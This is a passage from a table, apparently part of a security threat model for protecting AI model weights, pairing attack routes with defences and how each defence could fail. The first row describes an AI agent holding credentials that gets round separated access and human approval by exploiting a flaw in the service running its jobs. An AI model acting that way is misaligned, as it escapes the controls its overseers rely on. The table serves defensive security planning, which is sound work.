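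| AI agent with credentials | Separate role without access; human approval | The agent finds a flaw in the service that runs its jobs |
| Unrecorded copy | Few storage locations; regular searches | Somebody makes a copy between searches |
| Weights in memory | Confidential computing | The protected hardware has a flaw |
| Provider's staff or signing keys | Confidential computing; output limits | Somebody tampers with the hardware |
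| Physical access | Guards; supervised entry | An armed group overpowers the guards |
| Imitation from the model's answers | Limits on queries; monitoring | The attacker spreads queries over many accounts |
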